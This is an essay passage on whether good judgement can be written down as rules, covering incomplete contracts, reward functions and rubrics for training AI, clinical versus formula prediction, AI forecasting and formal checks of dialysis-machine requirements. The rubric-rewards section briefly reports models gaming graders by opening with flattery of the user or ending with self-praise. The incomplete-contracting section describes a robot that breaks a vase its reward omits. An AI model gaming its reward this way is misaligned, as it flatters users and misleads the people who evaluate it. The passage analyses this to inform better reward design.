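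In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell claimed that nobody can codify what a good person knows about how to act. He followed Aristotle, who held that general statements about conduct are true only for the most part. However carefully people wrote down their moral outlook as rules, he argued, they would meet cases where applying the rules mechanically struck them as wrong, even though they had not changed their minds.

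Suppose a woman has promised her father that she will never move him to a nursing home. She believes in keeping promises, except when doing so would put someone in danger. He then becomes so confused that he leaves the gas on, and the exception seems to apply. But on his clear days he says that he understands the danger and would rather die in his own kitchen. She could add a clause about clear days, and then another about the neighbours upstairs, but she would have to judge each case before she could write the clause that covers it.

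McDowell expects readers to object that a person who acts rationally must be following some principle, even if nobody has managed to state it. He answers with Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has learned to add 2. The pupil gets every number right up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic, our confidence that others will go on as we do rests on shared human responses and practices, not on a rule that works in the mind like a machine.

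If he is right, we have one less reason to expect an ethical code to exist, but that doesn't prove there isn't one. "Add 2" is easy to program, whatever the reason people agree about it. The evidence that ethics can't be codified is long experience of exceptions like the father's, and a defender of codes can always hope that a longer code would cover them.

McDowell's argument also concerns principles that a person could state and apply. A program that learns from thousands of decisions might reproduce a good person's verdicts even if nobody had stated the principle behind them, just as image classifiers sort cats from dogs without a definition of either. Somebody would still have to judge, without a written test, whether the program's verdicts were good.

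### Problems with no stopping rule

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and urban planning at Berkeley, called tasks such as reducing street crime "wicked problems". Two of the ten features they list concern the standard of success. First, a wicked problem has no stopping rule. A chess player knows when the game is over, but planners working on crime stop because they run out of time, money or patience. Second, people judge proposed solutions as better or worse rather than true or false, and a shopkeeper and a teenager may disagree about which is better.

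The lack of a rule for when to stop searching is weak evidence that the standard of success is open. A courier with 30 addresses can visit them in about 2.65 × 10³² different orders, so she will probably stop looking long before she has found the shortest route. But each route has an exact length, and she can always tell which of two routes is shorter. Routes are also better or worse rather than true or false, so that feature alone does not make a standard open either. The standard is open only when people do not agree on what to measure, or when they would change the measure after seeing the result. This is often the case in crime policy, where planners can count burglaries but residents may find that they also care about how often the police stop their children.

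### Contracts that leave gaps

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies*, observe that contracts typically assign broad rights instead of naming a specific action for every event, and that lawmakers leave constitutions vague so that people can adapt them. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, calls a contract incomplete if its terms depend less fully on how the future turns out than the parties would like.

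He lists three common explanations for gaps in contracts. A court may be unable to verify some of the facts, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe them, or writing them all down may cost too much. Economists including Oliver Hart have used such gaps to explain ownership. If a power station's contract with a coal mine does not mention floods, whoever owns the mine decides what to do with it after a flood.

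The strongest reply comes from economics. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that parties to a contract are often no worse off for being unable to describe the future. Because people ultimately care about their payoffs, meaning how well off they end up, a contract can specify payoffs and the parties can fill in the physical details later.

Their simplest example is a buyer who will need one unit of a good next year. The right good will be worth 100 to her and any other good nothing, but neither she nor the seller can yet say what the right good will be. They agree that the seller will describe a good next year, and that she will either accept it and pay 100 or reject it and pay nothing. This gives the seller a strong incentive to offer the right one. If she wants a share of the gain, the seller can pay it to her when they make the agreement.

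Maskin works through a harder case, to which we can add some numbers. A seller is going to design a machine, and the buyer is going to develop a part for it. The seller's research raises the machine's value to the buyer, *v*, and the buyer's work on the part lowers the seller's cost of production, *c*. Both will know *v* and *c* by the time of the sale, but a court will not be able to check either number. The contract requires the buyer to announce *v* and the seller to announce *c*, and sets the price at *v* + *c* − 65. If *v* is 100 and *c* is 30, the price is 65. Before they subtract what they spent on research and on the part, the seller and the buyer are left with

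$$(v+c-65)-c=v-65 \qquad\text{and}\qquad v-(v+c-65)=65-c$$

The seller therefore gains all of any increase in value, and the buyer gains all of any saving in cost, so each has a reason to invest the efficient amount.

The buyer might be tempted to announce a value of 60, which would cut the price to 25. The contract therefore allows the seller to challenge her. She then has to pay a fine and choose between buying the machine for 80 and going without it. If it were worth 60 to her, she would refuse it, since she would lose 20 by buying it. Because it is worth 100, she gains 20 by buying it, which shows that she lied. A seller who challenges an honest buyer has to pay a penalty twice as large as the fine. If the fines are large enough, both tell the truth and nobody pays one. The result is as good for them as if they had been able to describe the machine at the start.

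### The conditions of the theorem

Maskin and Tirole say that for this to work, both parties must know afterwards what has happened, a court must be able to check whether a proposed action is feasible, and the parties must be able to keep to their agreement. A penalty for a false challenge has to go to an outsider, because otherwise the buyer could profit by making a justified challenge fail. But both parties would rather share the money than give it away, so they have a motive to cancel the contract. Maskin's remedy is a coin toss that makes the challenger either pay the other party a large sum or receive one. The toss is worth nothing on average to a buyer who is indifferent to risk, but a seller who dislikes risk will try hard to avoid it.

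*Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), by Oliver Hart and John Moore, responds to Maskin and Tirole with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis. Maskin says that in this model, which has a vast number of possible states, mechanisms like his do no better than no contract. He adds that the result depends on the parties being free to renegotiate and indifferent to risk.

Another condition is that facts with no effect on payoffs must not carry useful evidence. Maskin and Tirole imagine a worker whose widgets come out blue if he works and red if he shirks, while their quality depends partly on luck. The buyer doesn't care about the colour. If the parties can foresee it, they can agree that the worker gets paid only for blue widgets, and bad luck won't reduce his pay. If they can't foresee it, his pay has to depend on quality, and he bears the risk. So facts that the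 parties can't describe in advance can matter, although Maskin and Tirole say that nearly all models in the incomplete-contracts literature rule such cases out.

Open cases fail the condition that the parties can assign probabilities to their possible payoffs. Maskin concedes that this may be too much to expect of real people. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini think the condition is unreasonable where contingencies are unforeseen, though they doubt that dropping it would have interesting consequences. Their doubt may be justified for an ordinary sale, since a firm can often estimate next year's profits without knowing next year's products. But the traveller had no idea what "none of the above" would be worth.

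When the standard itself is open, knowing the facts does not settle the decision. The buyer knows that the machine is worth 100 to her, and the fines only make her reveal it. The frail woman deciding about dialysis may have no such number to reveal, even after her doctors have told her everything they know. The heirs may each know exactly how much every object is worth to them, but a mechanism that made them reveal these values would still leave them arguing over whether the nursing should count.

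They could agree on a procedure instead, such as letting one sort the objects into two piles and the other choose a pile. Neither has to define fairness for this to work. But the procedure treats their claims as equal, so the one who did the nursing may refuse it.

### Goals for machines as incomplete contracts

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, applied these ideas to artificial intelligence in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018). Designers often give an AI system its goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this formula to an incomplete contract. Suppose a robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day there is a vase in the way. The designers left vases out of the formula, so the robot loses no reward by knocking it over, whereas a human worker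 with an equally short contract would walk round it.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to the setting of a human contract, in which courts supply missing terms and workers know the customs of their trade and what other people would think of them. They therefore suggest building machines that can use this outside structure to fill the gaps, as people do. Language models trained on human writing have since learned many of these unstated terms, and one of them would probably warn a mover about the vase. That helps where people share a custom, but custom offers much less guidance where they still disagree, as they do about how to share out scarce organs.

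### An attempted proof about harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims something stronger, that a complete specification of harm for AI systems is mathematically impossible. The argument uses information theory. Let *O* be the truth about whether a situation is harmful and *I* the information in the specification. The entropy *H*(*O*) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about *O* before consulting the specification, and *H*(*O* | *I*) measures the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information is the difference between them:

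$$I(O;I)=H(O)-H(O\mid I)$$

Young's theorem is that the mutual information *I*(*O*; *I*) is always less than the entropy *H*(*O*), so some uncertainty always remains. In the proof sketch, the truth about harm is external to the specification and therefore contains information that the specification lacks. A perfect specification would leave nothing out, so no specification is perfect.

The first step assumes what Young needs to prove, because a record can fully capture something external to it. If a fair coin lands in the next room and somebody correctly writes down "heads", the coin is external to the notebook, its entropy was one bit, and the note captures the whole bit. Harm may well differ from a coin in this respect, but to show that, the proof would have to use something specific to harm, and it uses only externality. One of Young's supporting arguments similarly infers from *H*(*O*)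 being greater than zero that some of that entropy must escape the specification, and the coin is a counterexample to that too.

When explaining how to test the theorem, Young replaces "less than" with "less than or equal to". This weaker statement is true of any two quantities of this kind, so no experiment could refute it, and it allows a perfect specification. Young also proposes to measure *H*(*O*) by how much people disagree, and gives an example in which 1,000 medical scenarios have an entropy of 0.8 bits. But if every rater agreed that the same 243 scenarios were harmful and the other 757 were not, the entropy of the labels would also be about 0.8 bits, so the figure can reflect a mixture of harmful and harmless cases rather than disagreement about them.

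Young does give a good example of an open standard. A medical team can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries. "Minimise harm" could mean minimising the total harm or minimising the worst injury to any one person, and the two may lead to different choices. A hospital can adopt either reading, but information theory does not help it choose. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions behind the proof. A later abstract, Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, repeats the conclusion that any specification of harm is necessarily incomplete. That may be true, but the theorem adds no reason to believe it beyond those already given by cases like this one and Hart's.

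### Writing a checker instead of an answer

Someone who cannot write down an answer, or a method for finding it, may still be able to specify how to check one. AI companies have relied heavily on this in mathematics and programming, through a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key or runs the code on a set of tests. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely.

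The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that such training raised one model's score on a demanding American school mathematics competition from about 16% to over 70%. Nobody gave the model worked solutions during training. The result supports Simon's view that machines can make progress without a human first laying out the method, but it depended on problems for which people already agreed what a correct answer was.

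Even in mathematics, people want more than a correct final answer, because a wrong argument can produce the right number. For DeepSeekMath-V2 (2025), DeepSeek trained a grader to score whole proofs against written criteria. The grader sometimes reported errors that did not exist, so DeepSeek trained another model to check its reports.

Even for code, which either passes its tests or fails them, the tests can be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code to solve each problem, and its solution is then checked with tests from the project. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which models had often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone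 has been competing on*. That makes at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 may be much lower, because OpenAI had picked the problems where faulty tests were most likely to show up.

For example, suppose a user asks for a function that converts dates but doesn't specify a name. If the original programmer called it `parse_date`, a test that checks for that name will reject a correct function called `read_date`. Fonseca and colleagues found the opposite fault in verified software, where a check that was always true accepted everything. The audit also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, so a pass might show only that a model had memorised the solution.

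This is evidence that people write bad checkers, even for code, and that the faults can go unnoticed for years. It is much weaker evidence that the standard was unsettled. The auditors could tell that the rejected solutions were correct, so they had a standard in mind that the tests didn't match. Most such tests can be repaired, just as the missing condition for wet runways can be added.

### Rubrics as rewards

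Most questions that people put to a doctor or a lawyer have no answer key. For these, developers have begun to use rubrics, which are lists of criteria with points attached. A second model reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. If *w*ⱼ is the number of points for criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, a common form of the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

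In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions. On HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by doctors, their method did better than training on a single overall mark from the grading model. So breaking a vague standard into parts can make it more useful, even if the parts don't capture everything in it.

Adding up points can rank a worse answer above a better one. Suppose a man writes that he has chest pain, and the rubric gives 10 points for telling him to call an ambulance and 3 points each for asking about his age, his medicines, his smoking and his family history. An answer that includes all four questions but omits the ambulance gets 12 points out of 22, while one that only tells him to call an ambulance gets 10. A doctor would prefer the second. The developers can raise the ambulance advice to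 20 points, but they have to notice the problem first, and the new weight would be wrong for a man who was already in hospital.

Models also gain points in ways the rubric's writers did not intend. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it is made a target. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025) describes having to add criteria against answers that opened with flattery of the user or ended with self-praise.

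Rubrics of this kind are usually written for a single question. Somebody writes the criteria for the man with chest pain after reading his message but before seeing any answer to it. The success of such rubrics therefore shows that people can often state a useful part of the standard once they have the case in front of them, which Hart would not have denied, but not that they could have stated it before seeing the case. Some developers now have a model write the rubric, which leaves the judgement about what matters in the case to the model, and somebody has to decide whether that judgement was good.

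A kidney specialist could write a fairly good rubric for a doctor's conversation with the woman considering dialysis. It would require the doctor to explain how many hours a week the treatment takes, describe what happens without it, ask how she wants to spend her time, and tell her that she can stop. A grader could check each of these. To add a criterion for whether she should start, the specialist would need to know how she will feel about those hours after a month of dialysis.

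## Whether expert judgement does better than formal rules

Even if the kidney specialist is right that no rubric could settle whether the frail woman should start dialysis, the specialist's advice might still be worse than a crude rule. Experts can weigh facts that no rule mentions, but they may also overlook facts that the rule does mention, or judge the same case differently on different days. This is the main objection to the argument that people should stay in charge because rules are incomplete.

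### What defenders of judgement claim

Aristotle called the ability to act well in particular cases practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that young people can excel at geometry but lack practical wisdom, because it deals with particulars, which people learn only from experience. When a law is too general for a case, he wants a decision that fits the facts, like the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos bent to the shape of a stone.

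In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave one reason why such experience is hard to turn into rules: people know more than they can tell. Most of us can pick a friend's face out of a crowd of thousands but can't say how we do it. Polanyi called this tacit knowledge.

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses in a newborn intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't explain how. Researchers took them through particular incidents and drew up a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became a training course.

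So the nurses had tacit knowledge, but much of it could be made explicit. Kahneman and Klein think any real skill of this kind depends on signs that somebody could specify in principle, even if the expert can't.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith calls what computers do "reckoning" and reserves the word "judgement" for thinking done with a commitment to getting the world right and responsibility for the result. On this view, a program can sort X-rays very accurately without understanding that they come from patients. That may be true, but commitment does not guarantee accuracy, and a doctor who cares deeply about her patients can be wrong more often than a formula.

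### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining the same facts about a person. A clinician can think them over and reach a conclusion, or a clerk can put them into a formula. He found about 20 studies that had tried both.

*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 men paroled from prisons in Illinois. Burgess listed 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were in each man's favour. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

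In another study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. A formula predicted the same grades using only an aptitude test and the student's school record. The counsellors had these and also personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about the student's life, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as accurately as the formula did, and men's grades less accurately.

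The inputs to a formula can be matters of judgement. A 1941 study of electroshock treatment for schizophrenia used a scale of 30 items, including psychiatrists' impressions of a patient's character, and the researcher set the weights by hand. Based on the figures that Grove and Meehl reproduce, the scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, while the psychiatric staff were right for about 45%.

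Grove, Zald and colleagues collected much more evidence in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), which covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies, the two methods were about equal in 65, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. (Grove and Meehl published a preliminary count of 64, 64 and 8 in 1996.) A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the difference between 50% and 60% correct. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

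Clinicians were very rarely better than the formula, which matters because a formula generally costs less. Almost half the studies were ties, though, so the evidence doesn't show that clinicians are usually worse. The clinicians never had less information than the formula, and in most of the studies they had more. Grove and Meehl looked for something that the eight studies in which clinicians did better had in common, such as a type of clinician or a kind of prediction, and found nothing.

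Where formal rules do better than experts, much of the reason is that people are inconsistent. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used 11 scores from a personality test to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg worked out the formula that best imitated that clinician's verdicts. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. Unlike the clinician, it gave each score the same weight every time. If the clinicians had tacit knowledge that the formulas missed, it generally improved their accuracy less than their inconsistency reduced it.

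### Unique patients

Some clinicians object that statistics describe groups, while they treat individuals. Grove and Meehl answer with the example of a prisoner who must play Russian roulette and can choose a six-chamber revolver with one live round or one with five live rounds. He will play only once and nobody is exactly like him, but he would be foolish to ignore the odds.

The objection to formal rules is based on a real difficulty. Clark is a woman, a pneumonia patient and someone whose family mentions a bad reaction to an antibiotic. The rate of penicillin allergy is different in each of these groups, so somebody has to decide which group to use. But a doctor who relies on experience also has to decide which of her past patients Clark resembles.

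Clinicians also say that they want to change what happens to a patient rather than predict it. Grove and Meehl reply that anyone who chooses a treatment relies on a prediction of its effects. In the notation of the first section, they are defending formulas for *p*(*s* | *x*), the probability of each outcome given the facts. Their reply is convincing about prediction, but it does not provide *u*, the value of each outcome, and the 136 studies did not test whether clinicians are good at judging that. A formula might predict better than her doctors how long the frail woman would live on dialysis, but she would still have to decide whether the extra months were worth the hours on the machine.

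### Crude formulas

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians usually choose the weights that best fit past cases. In a 1979 paper on what he called improper linear models, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that equal or even random weights can do nearly as well, as long as each input counts in the right direction.

A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose that two inputs have the same spread and are unrelated to each other, and that the best formula counts the first twice as heavily as the second. The correlation between its scores and those of a formula that simply adds the two is

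$$\frac{2\times 1+1\times 1}{\sqrt{2^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.95$$

The two formulas therefore rank people in nearly the same order. The agreement is even closer if the inputs are correlated, as school grades and test scores are. With a correlation of 0.5 between the inputs, the figure rises to 0.98.

Weights still make some difference. In the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed, formulas with fitted weights did best and plain sums of raw scores did less well. One likely reason is that raw scores come in different units. If you add an income in euros to an age in years, for example, the age barely affects the total.

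The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes rely on a formula that a smart eight-year-old could calculate. They add that discovering the formula takes expertise. Someone has to know that previous offences matter and eye colour doesn't, and whether each factor raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes's results support using expert judgement to choose the inputs and arithmetic to combine them.

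### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula uses a professor's age, academic subject and personality to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick to the 90%. The formula has no input for broken legs, and adding one would not cover the other unexpected events that could keep a professor at home. This is McCarthy's qualification problem again, and here a person who can respond to an unlisted fact has an advantage.

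But a broken leg is an unusually good reason to overrule a formula, because the injury is certain and would clearly stop someone from going to the cinema. A parole board member's impression that a prisoner is sincere is a much weaker reason, though it may seem just as strong at the time.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases in which a formula is right 800 times. An expert reviews its answers and reverses 100 of them. Each reversal either spoils a right answer or corrects a wrong one. If the formula was right in 70 of the 100, the expert loses 70 correct answers and gains 30, and the total falls to 760. If it was right in only 20, she loses 20 and gains 80, and the total rises to 860. In general, if the formula was right in *k* of the reversed cases, the total is

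$$800-k+(100-k)=900-2k$$

The expert therefore breaks even at *k* = 50. If she had picked the 100 cases at random, the formula would have been right in about 80 of them and the total would have been about 740. The expert who ends up at 760 therefore has some skill, because she picks cases in which the formula is less reliable than usual. She still does harm because the formula is more likely than not to be right even in those cases, although she can truthfully cite 30 in which she caught its mistakes.

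The break-even point moves if one kind of error is much worse than the other. A doctor who changes "give penicillin" to "give a different antibiotic" in 100 cases may do good even if the penicillin would have been safe in 95 of them.

In most of the studies that Grove and colleagues collected, the clinicians had extra information that could have revealed exceptional facts, the kind that justify overriding a formula, yet they seldom predicted better than the formula did. Either the information rarely contained such facts, or the clinicians found some but lost the benefit by making too many other changes. The overall scores don't show which explanation is right. A hospital could find out by recording each time a doctor departs from a formula and what happens to the patient. Grove and Meehl think a supervised clerk could keep that sort of record.

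### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein began from opposite experiences. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He stayed sure even after reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless. Klein had studied fire commanders, who had seen enough fires that the first plan they thought of was a good one. They usually considered only that plan, imagined carrying it out, and acted if they saw nothing wrong with it.

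They were surprised to agree on when to trust such intuitions. The environment has to be regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen, and the expert needs long practice in it with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is no guide, since people feel it whether or not they have the skill.

Prompt feedback does not improve experts' judgement if it is misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and his predictions kept coming true because he was infecting them.

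Medicine comes closer to meeting these conditions than diplomacy or economic policy does. Kahneman and Klein consider it a fairly regular environment, but physicians appear on both a list of professions with real expertise and a list of those without it, because they are skilled at some tasks and not at others. A nurse who suspects an infection learns within a day or two whether she was right, but a doctor who advises a patient against dialysis never sees how that patient would have done on it.

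Expert judgement does worse in diplomacy, at least over long periods. Kahneman and Klein regard long-term political forecasts as close to impossible. But they class warfare with poker, because good moves reliably improve the odds in both even though the result is uncertain. A diplomat who has sat through hundreds of negotiating sessions may have learned to recognise when the other side is about to give way, yet have no special insight into what the region will look like in ten years.

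Central banks seem to have trouble mainly with getting clear feedback on their decisions. A change in interest rates can take a year or more to have its full effect on prices, and by then an oil shock or an election may also have affected prices. A committee that meets eight times a year makes 80 decisions in a decade, perhaps only a handful of them at the start of a recession.

Where intuition fails these conditions, a formula cannot always replace it, because formulas have requirements of their own. Kahneman and Klein say that building one requires confidence in the list of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, circumstances that are unlikely to change, and enough benefit to justify the cost. They think formulas should be used for consumer lending decisions, which meet all these requirements. A confrontation between two nuclear powers meets almost none of them,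 so people will have to decide what to do, even if their record gives little reason to trust them.

### Forecasting tournaments

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, tested political judgement by asking experts for long-term forecasts of political and economic events and comparing the forecasts with what happened. By 2005, the experts had clearly done no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was at fault, because such events can depend on chance. For example, much of the twentieth century depended on Hitler, Stalin and Mao, each of whom could have been born a girl.

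Later tournaments showed that some people are good at forecasts over shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of the most accurate participants, called "superforecasters". They could predict, 300 days ahead, which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This is compatible with Tetlock's earlier result, since 300 days is not the long term and tournament forecasters are scored regularly, while political experts usually are not.

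The Brier score, a common score for forecasts, is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

AI has been catching up quickly on such questions. In October 2025 the best language model on ForecastBench, a running test by the Forecasting Research Institute, had a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. An AI system came 37th of 551 in that summer's Metaculus Cup, a contest on a public forecasting site. Metaculus (2026) said in February that its professional forecasters were still ahead, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027.

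In July the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI systems had matched superforecasters. On 5 September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

Both results have caveats. Parity on ForecastBench means the difference was too small to be statistically reliable. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* acknowledges that the superforecasters' median still ranked first. The human panel had last answered in 2024, on a different set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the competing AI firms, compares the cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict head-to-head test. Even so, the same writer has changed their mind since a year earlier, when they thought the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

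These systems are language models that look up news and documents and reason about them. Nobody wrote down a rule that leads from the documents to the forecast, so the systems are not formulas in Meehl's sense, and their success adds little to the case for simple formulas. It is stronger evidence against the idea that only someone with lived experience can weigh up a new situation. Telling the Future describes a change of mind, from thinking that tacit knowledge of how things tend to go was a large part of forecasting to suspecting that people often use it as a substitute for research they have no time to do. For example, an AI system worked through Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question.

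### Questions that somebody can score

The organisers of a tournament have to say beforehand what will count as a yes. One question in the summer cup was whether an American state or a European Union country would restrict the building of data centres, so the organisers had to define a restriction and set a deadline. They can't use a question if nobody can agree on a rule for settling it. Tournaments therefore leave out disputes over what is fair, like the heirs'. They also leave out events that nobody has thought to ask about. The 136 studies of clinicians have a similar limit, because Grove and colleagues could include only predictions that somebody had scored against an outcome.

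Governments have begun to buy such forecasts anyway. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that one AI forecasting company, Mantic, has worked for the British government. But ministers mostly need to know what would happen if they did one thing rather than another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts consulted for the article thought AI systems were still behind the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

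An accurate conditional forecast may not show a minister what effect a decision would have. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of war at 30% if a government closes its embassy and 5% if it keeps it open. Governments tend to close embassies when they already expect fighting, so the gap doesn't show that closing this one would make war more likely. Once the government has closed the embassy, nobody can score the forecast for keeping it open.

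## Treating a particular patient under general guidelines

A haemodialysis machine draws blood from a patient, cleans it with a filter and pumps it back. Deciding whether to connect a particular patient to one can be very hard, but engineers can write down most of what the machine itself has to do. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, took 64 safety requirements for such a machine and used a language model to translate them into formal logic. In one of their examples, an alarm has to sound if the machine is giving an extra dose of fluid, called a bolus, and more than 400 millilitres have gone in:

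$$\text{bolus}\wedge(\text{volume}>400)\rightarrow\text{alarm}$$

The input model has 85 variables, such as pressures, flow rates and whether an alarm is on. Once the requirements are written as formulas, a program called a solver can check them for contradictions, and here it found none. The solver can also mark answers. Hall and Eiers prepared 65 questions about what the machine must do in a given state. The language model alone answered 55.4% correctly. Its score rose to 98.5% when the solver responded to each mistake with a concrete situation in which the language model's answer would break a requirement. The solver could fully check every answer, because an answer is correct exactly when it follows from the formulas.

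Translating the English requirements into formulas was less straightforward. The model translated each of the 64 requirements five times, and 12 came out with more than one meaning. For example, a requirement that the cleaning fluid stay between 33°C and 40°C doesn't make clear whether exactly 40°C is allowed. Rewording removed the disagreement in all 12 cases. But five matching translations are only weak evidence that the formula is what the engineers meant, since one model can make the same mistake five times. Hall and Eiers accept that there is no answer key to check the translations against, and leave the final wording to a person.

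The solver also marked two requirements as redundant. One covers the case where the pressure in the tube that returns the blood falls below its lower limit. Another requirement keeps that pressure at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so under the requirements this case never occurs. But on a ward, a needle can slip out of a patient's arm and the pressure can drop regardless of the requirements. An engineer who deleted the "redundant" requirement would be wrongly assuming that nothing outside the system can affect the pressure. Hall and Eiers sensibly recommend reviewing such cases before changing anything.

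Parts of a doctor's work can also be put into formal language. *Semantic based model of Conceptual Work Products for formal verification* (Madkour, Butler and colleagues, 2020) specifies how a multiple sclerosis clinic tracks its patients' treatment plans between visits. Each plan has a state, such as "progressing", "hung" or "complete", and rules determine how it moves from one to the next. A program can use such rules to find a patient whose scan nobody has booked. It can't determine whether she needed the scan, and a plan could pass through every state on time and still be wrong for her.

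### Facts, options and aims in one decision

Suppose the frail woman from the first section also has diabetes and heart failure, as many older patients with failing kidneys do. If she doesn't want dialysis, she can have conservative management, in which doctors monitor her and treat symptoms such as nausea and swelling without cleaning her blood.

Some facts the patient's doctors lack, such as how fast her kidneys are getting worse, could go into a formula if they were known. *Dialysis versus conservative kidney management in older adults*, a review of 11 studies, includes one in which researchers developed a tool for estimating a patient's chance of dying within two years with and without dialysis. Other facts don't exist yet, such as whether her daughter will still be able to drive her to the clinic three times a week next winter.

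Doctors know most of the possible outcomes of dialysis, such as infections, tiredness and itching, but the list of options is less complete. Fox (1990), in *Safe expert systems*, observed that the options in a medical decision may not have been fully worked out when somebody has to choose, and he wanted decision-support programs to be able to formulate new ones. The woman could start now, wait until she feels worse, or have dialysis at home that uses the lining of her abdomen. She could also try the machine for two months and then stop, but her doctor might not think to suggest this until she mentions that her greatest fear is being unable to stop.

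A patient's aims are the hardest part of applying general guidelines to her care. *Dialysis may prolong life for older patients, but not by much* (Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024) describes Georgia Outlaw, a 77-year-old retired social worker who had watched relatives come home from dialysis exhausted and go to bed. She refused it, saying she would not spend her days "bound to some procedure" that would neither extend her life nor help her. Her doctors could correct her mistaken belief that dialysis could not extend her life, but they could not tell her in the same way how much she should value a longer life of that kind.

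### What the studies of dialysis measured

For a long time doctors had little good evidence even on survival. A review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found no randomised studies comparing dialysis with conservative management in older people. Researchers instead imitated a trial using the records of 20,440 older patients in the American veterans' health system. Over the next three years, those who started dialysis straight away lived for an average of 770 days, 77 days longer than those who never started. Manjula Tamura, one of the researchers, says in U.S. Medicine's *Early Dialysis Leads to Modest Gains in Life Expectancy, Less Home Time* that they also spent less time at home. Their additional time in hospitals, nursing homes and rehabilitation centres therefore exceeded the 77 days they gained. Because patients were not randomly assigned to dialysis, differences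 in their health beforehand could explain some of the result.

*The Lancet* published a randomised trial, Prepare for Kidney Care, in November 2026. According to its protocol, *Preparing for responsive management versus preparing for renal dialysis*, British kidney units recruited patients with very poor kidney function who were either at least 80, or 65 to 79 with frailty or several illnesses. The researchers assigned 217 people to prepare for dialysis and 228 to prepare for conservative management. They compared the groups in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as a fraction of 1.

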